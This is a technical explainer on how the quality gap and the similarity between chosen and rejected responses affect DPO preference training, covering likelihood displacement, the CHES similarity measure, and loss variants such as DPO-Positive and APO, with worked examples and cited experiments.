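# Near misses and obvious failures in preference data: how the gap and the similarity between chosen and rejected responses affect training

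## What a preference pair is, and two ways a rejected response can be close

In preference training, a language model learns from comparisons between responses. Developers have already trained the model on a large amount of text, so that it can predict the next word, and usually on sample conversations, so that it answers prompts instead of merely continuing them. They then train it on preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labeled as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). Collections of these pairs are large. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 260,000 pairs in the recipe for Olmo 3, an open family of models.

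Whoever assembles a preference dataset has to decide how bad the rejected responses should be, and the right choice is not obvious. A near miss might teach the model a fine distinction, but it might also teach little, or teach the wrong thing if the label is wrong. The label on a plainly bad response is safe, but the model may have already learned to avoid such responses. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that earlier work disagreed, with two teams reporting that larger gaps in quality help and two others reporting that moderate gaps do. Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "near miss", which can mean that the rejected response is close to the chosen one in quality or in wording. A response can be close in one of these ways without being close in the other.

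### Where the pairs come from

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which developers sample two answers to each prompt from the model and a human annotator picks the better one. Because human labour is slow and expensive, many developers instead use a judge model, a language model instructed to score or compare responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers of Tülu 3, another open model, collected answers to 271,000 prompts from several strong models and had GPT-4o score them. The top-scoring answer became the chosen response and a lower-scoring one became the rejected response. The scoring alone cost about $10,000.

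A reward model can also supply the label. This is a network trained to predict preference by giving each response to a prompt a single score. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) sampled five responses to each prompt, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as the pair.

Researchers can even label pairs without looking at the responses. Geng and colleagues used model size as a proxy for quality. A model with 3 billion parameters wrote every chosen response, and one from the same family with 1.5 billion wrote every rejected one. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses the same method with a much larger size gap, between models of 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters.

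The source of the responses matters as well as the source of the label. A response is on-policy if the developers sampled it from the model they are training, and off-policy otherwise. Most ready-made collections are off-policy, including UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with responses from many models. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) wanted to use UltraFeedback to improve Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and estimated that weaker models had written about 80% of the dataset's winning responses.

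### What training does with a pair

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the chosen response $y_w$ and does not use the rejected response $y_l$. It minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to $y_w$.

Training a reward model needs both halves, and a rule that connects scores to preferences. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model:

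$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$. The function $r$ gives the score of a response, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores are each preferred half the time. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points gives it a 95% chance. To fit the reward model, developers minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, which pushes the score of each chosen response above that of its rejected partner. Both the probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt would change neither.

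In the older pipeline, reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate reward model. The best solution to that reinforcement-learning problem is already known: it is the starting model with the probability of each response multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the total is 1. Turned round, the equation gives the reward in terms of the probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry formula that term cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

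$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad \text{with} \quad s(y) = \beta \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. The implicit reward of a response, $s(y)$, is $\beta$ times the log of how many times likelier the response has become since training began. At the first step the model and its copy are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made the chosen response twenty times likelier and the rejected one twenty times less likely, the implicit rewards are about 0.3 and −0.3, and the loss has fallen to 0.44. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*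 (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a common variant that divides each implicit reward by the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the response, which reduces a bias towards length.

Because DPO trains on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, it can teach something quite unlike what SFT teaches from the same data. Geng and colleagues showed this using the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. After SFT on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4, since it was imitating texts with fewer headings than its own. After DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one, it wrote 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. The model had learned to write more headings, and it went far past the number in any training response. When both responses had three headings,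 the average after DPO was 6.1, close to where it started.

A preference pair contains no information about whether either response is good. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a model that usually produces responses worth 9 out of 10 and is trained on a pair whose chosen response is worth 8 and whose rejected response is worth 6. Raising the probability of the chosen response could make that model worse.

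### Close in quality, close in wording

An example shows the difference between the two kinds of closeness. The prompt is "How many days lie between 3 March and 10 April?" and the chosen response is "March has 31 days, so 28 remain after 3 March. Adding the 10 days of April gives 38 days." This response could be paired with four different rejected responses.

| | Large quality gap | Small quality gap |
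|---|---|---|
| **Similar wording** | The same text, but ending "gives 48 days" | The same text, but ending "gives a figure that is 38 days" |
| **Different wording** | "Tomatoes grow best in full sun." | "38 days." |

The quality gap is how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one. Similarity is how much the two have in common, in wording or in the model's internal representation of them, regardless of quality. The answer with 48 is a near miss in wording only, because it differs from the chosen text by one digit but is wrong. The bare "38 days" is a near miss in quality only, because it is correct but leaves out the working. The clumsy version is a near miss in both, and the remark about tomatoes is a near miss in neither.

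Similarity matters because a pair carries a single label for everything that differs between its two responses. The 48 answer differs from the chosen response in only one way, so the label can only refer to that difference. The tomato reply differs in topic, in length, and in whether it includes numbers or working, and a model could reduce its loss by learning to favour the chosen response on any of these. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call this a credit assignment problem, meaning that the label does not identify which difference led to the preference.

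The two kinds of distance did not rise together in Huang and Goyal's collections. Pairs written entirely by LLaMA-2-7B-Chat differed by 427 token edits on average, with a reward-model margin of 0.028. When Gemma-2-9B-IT wrote one response and Mistral-7B-Instruct the other, the texts differed more (542 edits) but the margin was smaller (0.020). Selection explains at least some of this, since the LLaMA pairs were the best and worst of five samples and the mixed pairs were single draws. So changing how the pairs are made will usually change both the edit distance and the margin.

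### Measuring the quality gap

The reward-model margin is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. It is easy to compute for a whole collection, but its units are arbitrary. The average margins in Huang and Goyal's collections run from 0.01 to 0.04. Taken literally in the Bradley–Terry formula, even the largest would mean that the better response wins only 51% of the time, so the margins are useful for little except ranking pairs under one reward model. The reward model's errors also distort the margin. If the model fails to penalize the wrong sum in the 48 answer, the margin will be close to zero although the true gap is large.

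A difference in judge scores is easier to interpret because it is usually measured in points on a scale from 1 to 5. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a judge model rate mathematical reasoning five times on each of five qualities, including factuality, logical flow between steps and lack of padding. In pairs from a 7-billion-parameter and a 3-billion-parameter model, the gap averaged 1.06 points for factuality and 0.53 for lack of padding. A single overall score would obscure this variation. It can also hide the fact that the rejected response is better in some respects. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) describes a prompt with six constraints, A to F, where one response satisfies A, B, C and D and the other satisfies D, E and F. The first is preferred because it satisfies four constraints rather than three, but training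 on the pair may teach the model that E and F are undesirable. Judges are also biased, and Curci and colleagues list length and formatting among the things that influence them. A judge that favors long answers would give the chosen response a much higher score than "38 days."

The third common measure is the difference in strength between the models that wrote the responses, regardless of the responses themselves. Lee and colleagues call this the generator-level delta, distinguish it from the sample-level delta within one pair, and note that two pairs from the same two models "can differ enormously". Geng and colleagues checked their labels, which were based on model size, against GPT-4o and found agreement on 80.5% of pairs. That is decent for a free label, but the judge did not confirm the order in about one pair in five. Huang and Goyal found something similar with Gemma and Mistral. Their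 reward model scored Gemma's response higher in roughly 70% of pairs, and when they marked Gemma's response as chosen every time, the average margin fell by half, from 0.020 to 0.010.

Habits of style are the other weakness of strength-based labels. Curci and colleagues work out how well one could guess the label from a single surface feature, such as bullet points, if the same two models write every pair:

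$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of responses with that feature from the stronger and the weaker model. If the stronger model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the weaker one 30%, then bullet points alone predict the label in 75% of pairs, and collecting more pairs does not help. The effect on behaviour can be unwelcome. When the researchers behind *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers* trained Olmo 3 on the strength-labelled half of its data alone, it went along with users' claims more often than when they trained it on the judge-labelled half alone.

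### Measuring similarity

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Some researchers count in characters and others in tokens. Counting in words, the 48 answer is 1 edit away from the chosen response, the clumsy version 4, "38 days" 17 and the tomato reply 19. The on-topic answer with the worst error is therefore the closest to the chosen response, as expected from a measure of wording. But edit distance can also be a poor measure of how alike two texts are. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) compares three summaries of an encyclopedia article on hot dogs, two of them haikus and the third a short sentence. By edit distance, one of the haikus was closer to the sentence than to the other haiku.

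Jaccard overlap is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. It is 0.88 for the 48 answer, 0.80 for the clumsy version, 0.13 for "38 days" and 0 for the tomato response. Word order and repetition do not affect it, so "3 March to 10 April" and "10 March to 3 April" have an overlap of 1.

The two measures of wording can rank collections differently by how close their pairs are. Among the judge-labelled pairs that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured, on-policy pairs were closer by Jaccard overlap (39% against 18%), but off-policy pairs were slightly closer by edit distance (1,203 characters against 1,258). Shorter off-policy responses would produce that pattern, since an edit distance can never exceed the length of the longer text.

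The difference in log-probability, $\lvert \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) \rvert$, measures how far apart the two responses are in likelihood under the reference model. Huang and Goyal include it, along with edit distance and the margin, in a ratio they call DCRM, because DPO works with probabilities and two texts with few words in common may be equally likely under the model. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, it averaged 32 on the model's own responses and 226 on the pairs from Gemma and Mistral. One set of Mistral pairs scored 159 under LLaMA-2 and 176 under a small LLaMA-3.2, so the value depends on the model as well as the pair. A small value doesn't show that two responses are alike, because a fluent reply about tomatoes could be exactly as probable as a correct sum. Length also affects the value. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so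 longer responses tend to be less probable.

### AlpacaEval 2

Many experiments on preference pairs use AlpacaEval 2 to measure results. This benchmark has 805 instructions of the kind that users give to a chatbot. The tested model and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the baseline scores 50% against itself by construction.

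Raw win rates reward long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it to be detailed instead of concise. To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the answer, the difference in length from the baseline's answer, and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recalculated. The result, the length-controlled win rate, estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. On this measure, the same two prompts moved GPT-4 Turbo's score only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by the votes of human users, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The name "AlpacaEval2" is not quite settled. *RainbowPO* (2024) uses it for the length-controlled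 version alone, while Huang and Goyal report both raw and length-controlled rates.

*Olmo 3* reports a length-controlled win rate of 21.8% for its 7-billion-parameter chat model after SFT and 43.3% after DPO. Differences of a few points are less trustworthy. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. The 0.98 correlation doesn't show that such small differences are reliable, because it comes from ranking 38 models of very different strength, whereas a study of preference pairs compares near-identical copies of one model. Figures from separate papers are even harder to compare because the judge can differ. Huang and Goyal, for example, used GPT-4o-mini to save money.

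## What training on a close pair does to the model's probabilities

Training changes a model in small steps, and the gradient of the loss sets the direction and size of each step. For one preference pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \, \underbrace{\sigma\big(s(y_l) - s(y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}} \, \Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

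A training step moves the parameters against this gradient, so the bracket pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's down. The weight, which lies between 0 and 1, scales this push. The label determines which response gets the plus sign, but the formula has no term for how much worse the rejected response is.

### How a pair loses its weight

The weight depends only on the implicit-reward margin, $s(y_w) - s(y_l)$. At the first step the margin is zero for every pair, so every pair has weight one half, including the pairs with the 48 answer and the tomato reply. As training separates a pair, its weight falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4, where the pair has almost no further effect. If training instead moves a pair to a margin of −2, its weight rises to 0.88.

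These margins require large changes in probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2 means that the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) since the start of training. For two unrelated 200-token responses, a shift of about 10% per token is enough. If the responses differ in only one token, nearly all of the change has to happen at that token. For example, if the chosen token started at a probability of 0.6 and the rejected one at 0.3, the rejected token would have to fall to about one in a billion. So pairs that are close in wording tend to keep their weight longest. Closeness in quality has no such direct effect, since two equally good answers in different words may be easy to tell apart.

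*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) followed this process in GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences. The average difference in log-probability between chosen and rejected responses grew from 11.7 after one pass through the data to 54.0 after 100 passes and 128.6 after 1,000. The weights of the easy pairs went to zero during training, so the later updates came from the harder pairs.

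### Words that both responses share

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each conditioned on everything before it. If two responses open with the same words, those words add the same terms to both sums, and the terms cancel when the DPO loss subtracts one sum from the other. The pair therefore gives the model no direct signal about the shared opening, good or bad, and the opening can be treated as part of the prompt. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) writes the DPO loss this way, with a partial solution as the prompt, an editor's correction as the chosen continuation and the model's own faulty text as the rejected one. It leaves testing this loss to future work.

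At the first token where the two responses differ, the training signal acts on only two logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Raising one token's log-probability means raising its logit and lowering every other logit in proportion to each one's own probability. Since the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same context, the proportional parts cancel, leaving +1 for the chosen token's logit, −1 for the rejected token's logit and 0 for all the others.

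The trouble starts after that point. Pal and colleagues (2024), in their paper on the Smaug models, analysed pairs that differ in a single token, and *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) summarises their finding as an unintended fall in the probability of preferred responses, "especially when completions are similar". A short calculation shows how this can happen. Take a later token that both responses contain, and let $p_w$ be its probability after the chosen text and $p_l$ its probability after the rejected text. If the two contexts are so alike that a change to the logit in one carries over to the other, the combined push on that logit is

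$$(1 - p_w) - (1 - p_l) = p_l - p_w$$

The push on a token is negative whenever the token is easier to predict after the chosen text. In the calendar example, the chosen response might begin "March has 31 days, so 28 remain" and the rejected one "March has 30 days, so 28 remain". The number 28 follows from 31 but not from 30, so the model might give it a probability of 0.9 after 31 and 0.4 after 30. The push on "28" is then −0.5. Training raises the probability of the correct "31" but lowers that of the correct "28", and the same can happen to every later word that makes more sense after the correct number. Whether the chosen response as a whole becomes more or less likely depends on how much text follows the difference. When the error is near the end, like the 48 in place of 38, few later words can lose probability.

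### The optimum for a whole dataset

A model trains on many pairs at once. Pan and colleagues worked out where DPO would end up if the model could assign any probability to any response. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones. The policy that minimises the loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

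This is the reference model with each response reweighted by how much more often it occurs as chosen than as rejected. The result assumes that the chosen and rejected responses in each pair are drawn independently from the two distributions, but it doesn't assume that the Bradley–Terry model is true.

If chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, then for any two responses $a$ and $b$, the data contain "$a$ beats $b$" with frequency proportional to $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$ and "$b$ beats $a$" with frequency proportional to $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(s(a) - s(b))$ equals the share of these comparisons that $a$ wins, which happens when each implicit reward is $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant. Solving for the model's probabilities gives the formula.

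If the chosen and rejected distributions are identical, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the best model is the reference model, so a large set of pairs between equally good responses, labelled at random, should teach the model nothing. Pan and colleagues extend the point to nearly identical distributions, where they expect little useful signal. This is right for the early steps, because the average gradient at the start is proportional to the difference between the two distributions, but it is less clearly right for the end of training. With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so at the optimum a response that is 10% more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones has 2.6 times its original weight, and one that is twice as common has 1,024 times. Training usually stops before it reaches this optimum.

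Many near misses also violate the independence assumption. When an editor corrects a model's answer, the chosen response depends on the rejected one. Suppose a prompt has three such corrections, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats D. B and C are each chosen once and rejected once, so both have a ratio of 1 and the formula doesn't favor B over C. But B is preferred to C in one of the pairs, and actual DPO training on all three would separate them. The chosen and rejected distributions can therefore overlap heavily while the individual pairs remain informative.

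### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends on the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, so it can decrease even when both rewards fall. If the chosen response becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the ratio of their probabilities grows fivefold and the loss decreases. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses even though training has reduced the loss.

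Training often lowers the probability of the chosen response as well as that of the rejected one. In the GPT-2 experiment above, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247 to −308, while that of the rejected responses fell from −259 to −437. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on this effect, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on test data as well as on the training pairs. The fall can also follow a brief rise, as it did for the chosen response's implicit reward under DPO in *ACPO* (2026), which trained models that take images as well as text.

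*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the logarithm leaves more room to lower the rejected answer's log-probability than to raise the chosen answer's. A chosen answer with a probability of 0.98 can gain at most about 0.02 in log-probability, because no probability exceeds 1, while the rejected answer's log-probability can fall without limit. Once the chosen answer is likely, almost all further reduction in the loss has to come from making the rejected answer less likely.

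That explains why the rejected response's probability falls so far, but not why the chosen response's probability also falls. Earlier work had attributed the second drop to the large number of training pairs, the length of responses or the limited capacity of models. To test whether these are necessary, Razin and colleagues trained three models with DPO on a single prompt, a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with in one token. The chosen token's probability dropped in every run, by between 0.21 and 0.96.

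| Model | Chosen token | Rejected token | Probability of chosen token | Among the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Training a model to say "No" instead of "Never" made it say "Yes", a word that appeared in no training pair. Some analyses, such as the one in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), treat every response as separately adjustable, so in them DPO does not update a response that never appears in the data. A neural network cannot adjust responses separately because the same parameters produce all of them.

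Razin and colleagues start their explanation with how a model scores the next token. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two lists. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, the difference between the unembeddings of the chosen and rejected tokens. This raises the logit of every token whose unembedding points in that direction.

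Suppose, in a toy example, that "No" is the chosen token and "Never" the rejected one. Let the unembedding of "Yes" be (1, 0), that of "No" (−1, 0) and that of "Never" (−2, 1), where the first number encodes agreement and "Never" is a stronger denial than "No". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, −1), which points towards agreement because the denial they share cancels out. Adding this difference to the hidden state changes the logit of "Yes" by 1, that of "No" by −1 and that of "Never" by −3. If these tokens started with probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, they end with 0.46, 0.53 and less than 0.01. "No" becomes much more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but it also loses more than a third of its probability to "Yes".

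*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves a similar result for a much cruder model, in which a text's probability depends only on how often each word occurs in it. In this model, DPO moves probability towards texts that contain only the word that most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one. For example, if the vocabulary has five equally likely words, the chosen text "A B C D" and the rejected text "A B C E" each start with a probability of 0.0016, as does "D D D D". If training adds 2 to the logit of D and subtracts 2 from that of E, the probability of the chosen text falls to 0.0006, while that of "D D D D" rises to 0.24. The result resembles the runaway headings in the experiment by Geng and colleagues, although no real language model ignores word order.

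### Which similarity predicts it

For responses longer than one token, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from the hidden states. It is called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the model's hidden states at each position of the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score means the two are more alike, and the theory predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. If $H_w$ is (3, 1), a rejected response with $H_l$ = (3, 0) scores −1, while one that points in another direction, with $H_l$ = (0, 3), scores −7. Length also matters, because the hidden states are summed rather than averaged. A rejected response twice as long as the first, with $H_l$ = (6, 0), scores 8.

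To test the prediction, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and took five subsets of 512 pairs, from the least to the most similar. They then trained a separate copy of each of the three models on each subset. For every model, ranking the subsets by CHES gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. The chosen responses became much less likely after training on the most similar subset and more likely after training on the least similar one.

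They repeated the procedure with edit distance, which Pal and colleagues had suggested as a cause, but it did not predict displacement. The chosen responses became more likely in nearly all of those subsets, including the ones with the most similar wording. The same was true of a simpler measure that compares only the last hidden states of the two responses.

This counts against the idea that similar wording alone makes a pair dangerous. It doesn't refute the calculation for pairs that differ in one token, because even the closest pairs in UltraFeedback are separately written answers, not edits of each other. There is also some doubt about what CHES measures, because the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one in high-scoring pairs and often shorter in low-scoring pairs. The subsets therefore differed in relative length as well as similarity, and the experiment does not show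 how much each contributed to the effect.

### Training a model to refuse, with the opposite result

In the same paper, displacement made two models less safe. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, and tried to make them refuse more. For each harmful prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, they sampled two responses from the model, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. They always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type.

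Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of prompts. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on prompts held back for testing. Although nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, probability had moved from the preferred refusals to compliance, much as it had moved from "No" to "Yes". Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences among refusals did not cause the drop.

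Pairs of the same type had the highest length-corrected CHES scores. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped as it had on the full data. Training on only the pairs with two refusals, or only the pairs with none, also lowered the refusal rate.

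The experiment is the clearest evidence that near misses can do harm, but the paired refusals were both similar in the model's representation and nearly equal in quality when judged on safety. Filtering by CHES removed mostly pairs with a small quality gap and kept mostly pairs with a large one. So the experiment doesn't show whether a pair of very similar responses with a large quality gap, such as a refusal and a minimally edited version that complies, would have caused the same harm.

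### When a falling probability does harm

When the chosen response loses probability, other responses gain it, and the harm depends on which ones. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell to 0.03, but lowercase "yes" was among the responses that gained the most, so a user would hardly notice the change.

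For a long response, the probability of the exact text is a poor guide to whether the model still gives answers of that kind, which is what matters. A text with a log-probability of −247 has essentially no chance of appearing word for word, so a fall to −308 makes no practical difference by itself. There are many good ways to write a travel itinerary, and probability that leaves one can easily go to another. A sum or a yes-or-no question has only one correct answer, so there is much less room for a harmless shift.

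If the model already writes better responses than the chosen one, as in the example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, a fall in both probabilities may be the best outcome. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following despite displacement, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting. Checking the responses a trained model produces is therefore more informative than tracking the probability of the chosen ones.

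### Other explanations

*MaPPO* (2025) describes an argument by Rafailov and colleagues that a fall in the chosen responses' probability is inevitable, however similar the chosen and rejected responses are. If developers first train the model to imitate the chosen responses, those responses become typical samples from the reference model. The average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over samples from the reference model is the negative of the KL divergence, which is never below zero, so any change to the model lowers the log-probability of such samples on average. The argument is sound for exact samples from the reference model. However, it cannot fully explain the fall, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had not gone through SFT, and found that chosen responses gained probability in the subsets with low CHES scores.

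Another account attributes the chosen response's decline to rejected responses that already have low probability under the model. A gradient step that lowers one token's logit raises the other logits in proportion to those tokens' current probabilities, so the most likely token gains most. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a unit step against a rejected token with almost no probability still changes them to 0.80, 0.14 and 0.06. This is called the squeezing effect. It doesn't occur at the token where the two responses first diverge, because the proportional changes from the two responses cancel there, but it can occur at any later token in the rejected response. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) lists it as one of three ways the loss can improve while the chosen response becomes less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses it to explain why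 on-policy data often works better, since the model's own responses are unlikely to start with very low probability.

The two accounts imply opposite ways to choose rejected responses. The rejected response should be further from the chosen one if similarity is the problem, but closer to what the model already writes if squeezing is the problem, which would rule out an irrelevant reply about tomatoes. Both accounts could be true, in which case the worst choices are responses very similar to the chosen one and responses very unlike what the model writes. In the refusal experiment, the models had written every response themselves and displacement still occurred, so on-policy responses are not enough to prevent it.

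*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) disputes that displacement is a defect. Chosen responses usually lie near the peaks of the reference model's distribution. The paper argues that a model learning a complex preference, as in general instruction-following, should spread its probability more widely, which lowers those peaks. It calls this policy smoothing and considers it part of learning such preferences. The claim is a hypothesis about which tasks behave this way, and it conflicts with the squeezing account, in which probability gathers at the peak. It also does little to justify displacement in the case of the refusals, where the probability went to responses that the training data had marked as worse.

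### Changing the loss

Most proposed repairs stop the chosen response from falling by changing the loss and leaving the data as they are. DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues, penalises any fall below the reference model. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) restates the penalty, and in terms of the implicit reward the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(s(y_w) - s(y_l) - \alpha \max\big(0, -s(y_w)\big)\Big)$$

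Pal and colleagues set $\alpha$ to whole numbers between 5 and 500. While the chosen response is at least as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. Below that point, each unit drop in the chosen reward counts $1 + \alpha$ times. If the implicit rewards are −0.1 for the chosen response and −0.4 for the rejected one, the DPO loss is 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start. With $\alpha = 5$, the DPO-Positive loss is 0.80, which is higher than at the start.

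A simpler method is to keep training the model to imitate the chosen response alongside DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Unlike DPO-Positive, the added SFT term keeps pushing up the chosen response's probability even when it is already above its starting value. The SFT term's weight also stays fixed as the margin grows, while the DPO part's weight shrinks, so the SFT term gains influence during training. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried five values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best AlpacaEval 2 result at 0.03. At 0.5 the two parts of the loss were about equal in size at the start of training, so at 0.03 the SFT term started as a small part of the loss. Contrastive preference optimization, which *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) adapts for corrected translations, also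 adds an SFT term but drops the reference model from the DPO part. In the refusal experiment, an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data by CHES raised the refusal rate more.

These methods assume that the chosen response deserves to become likelier. Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced, makes that a decision for the developer. It has two main versions:

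$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(s(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(s(y_l)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma\big(s(y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

APO-zero uses separate loss terms to raise the chosen response's probability above its starting value and lower the rejected response's probability below its starting value. It suits data whose chosen responses are better than what the model writes. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected response's further, which suits a model that is already better than its chosen responses. At the first step, APO-down's upward and downward pushes on the chosen response cancel exactly, and only the rejected response's probability changes. As the margin between the two responses grows, the upward push weakens and the chosen response's probability begins to fall. In the APO paper's experiments, the version that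 suited the data usually did better than DPO.

APO also weights updates differently from DPO. Its weights have the form $\sigma(z)(1 - \sigma(z))$, which is 0.25 at $z = 0$ and falls to 0.10 at $z = \pm 2$ and 0.02 at $z = \pm 4$. In APO-zero, a response whose probability has moved far from its starting value therefore stops receiving large updates, even if it moved the wrong way. DPO, by contrast, gives a pair with a margin of −4 a weight of 0.98. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that DPO's implicit rewards on held-out pairs first rose like those of APO-zero and later fell like those of APO-down.

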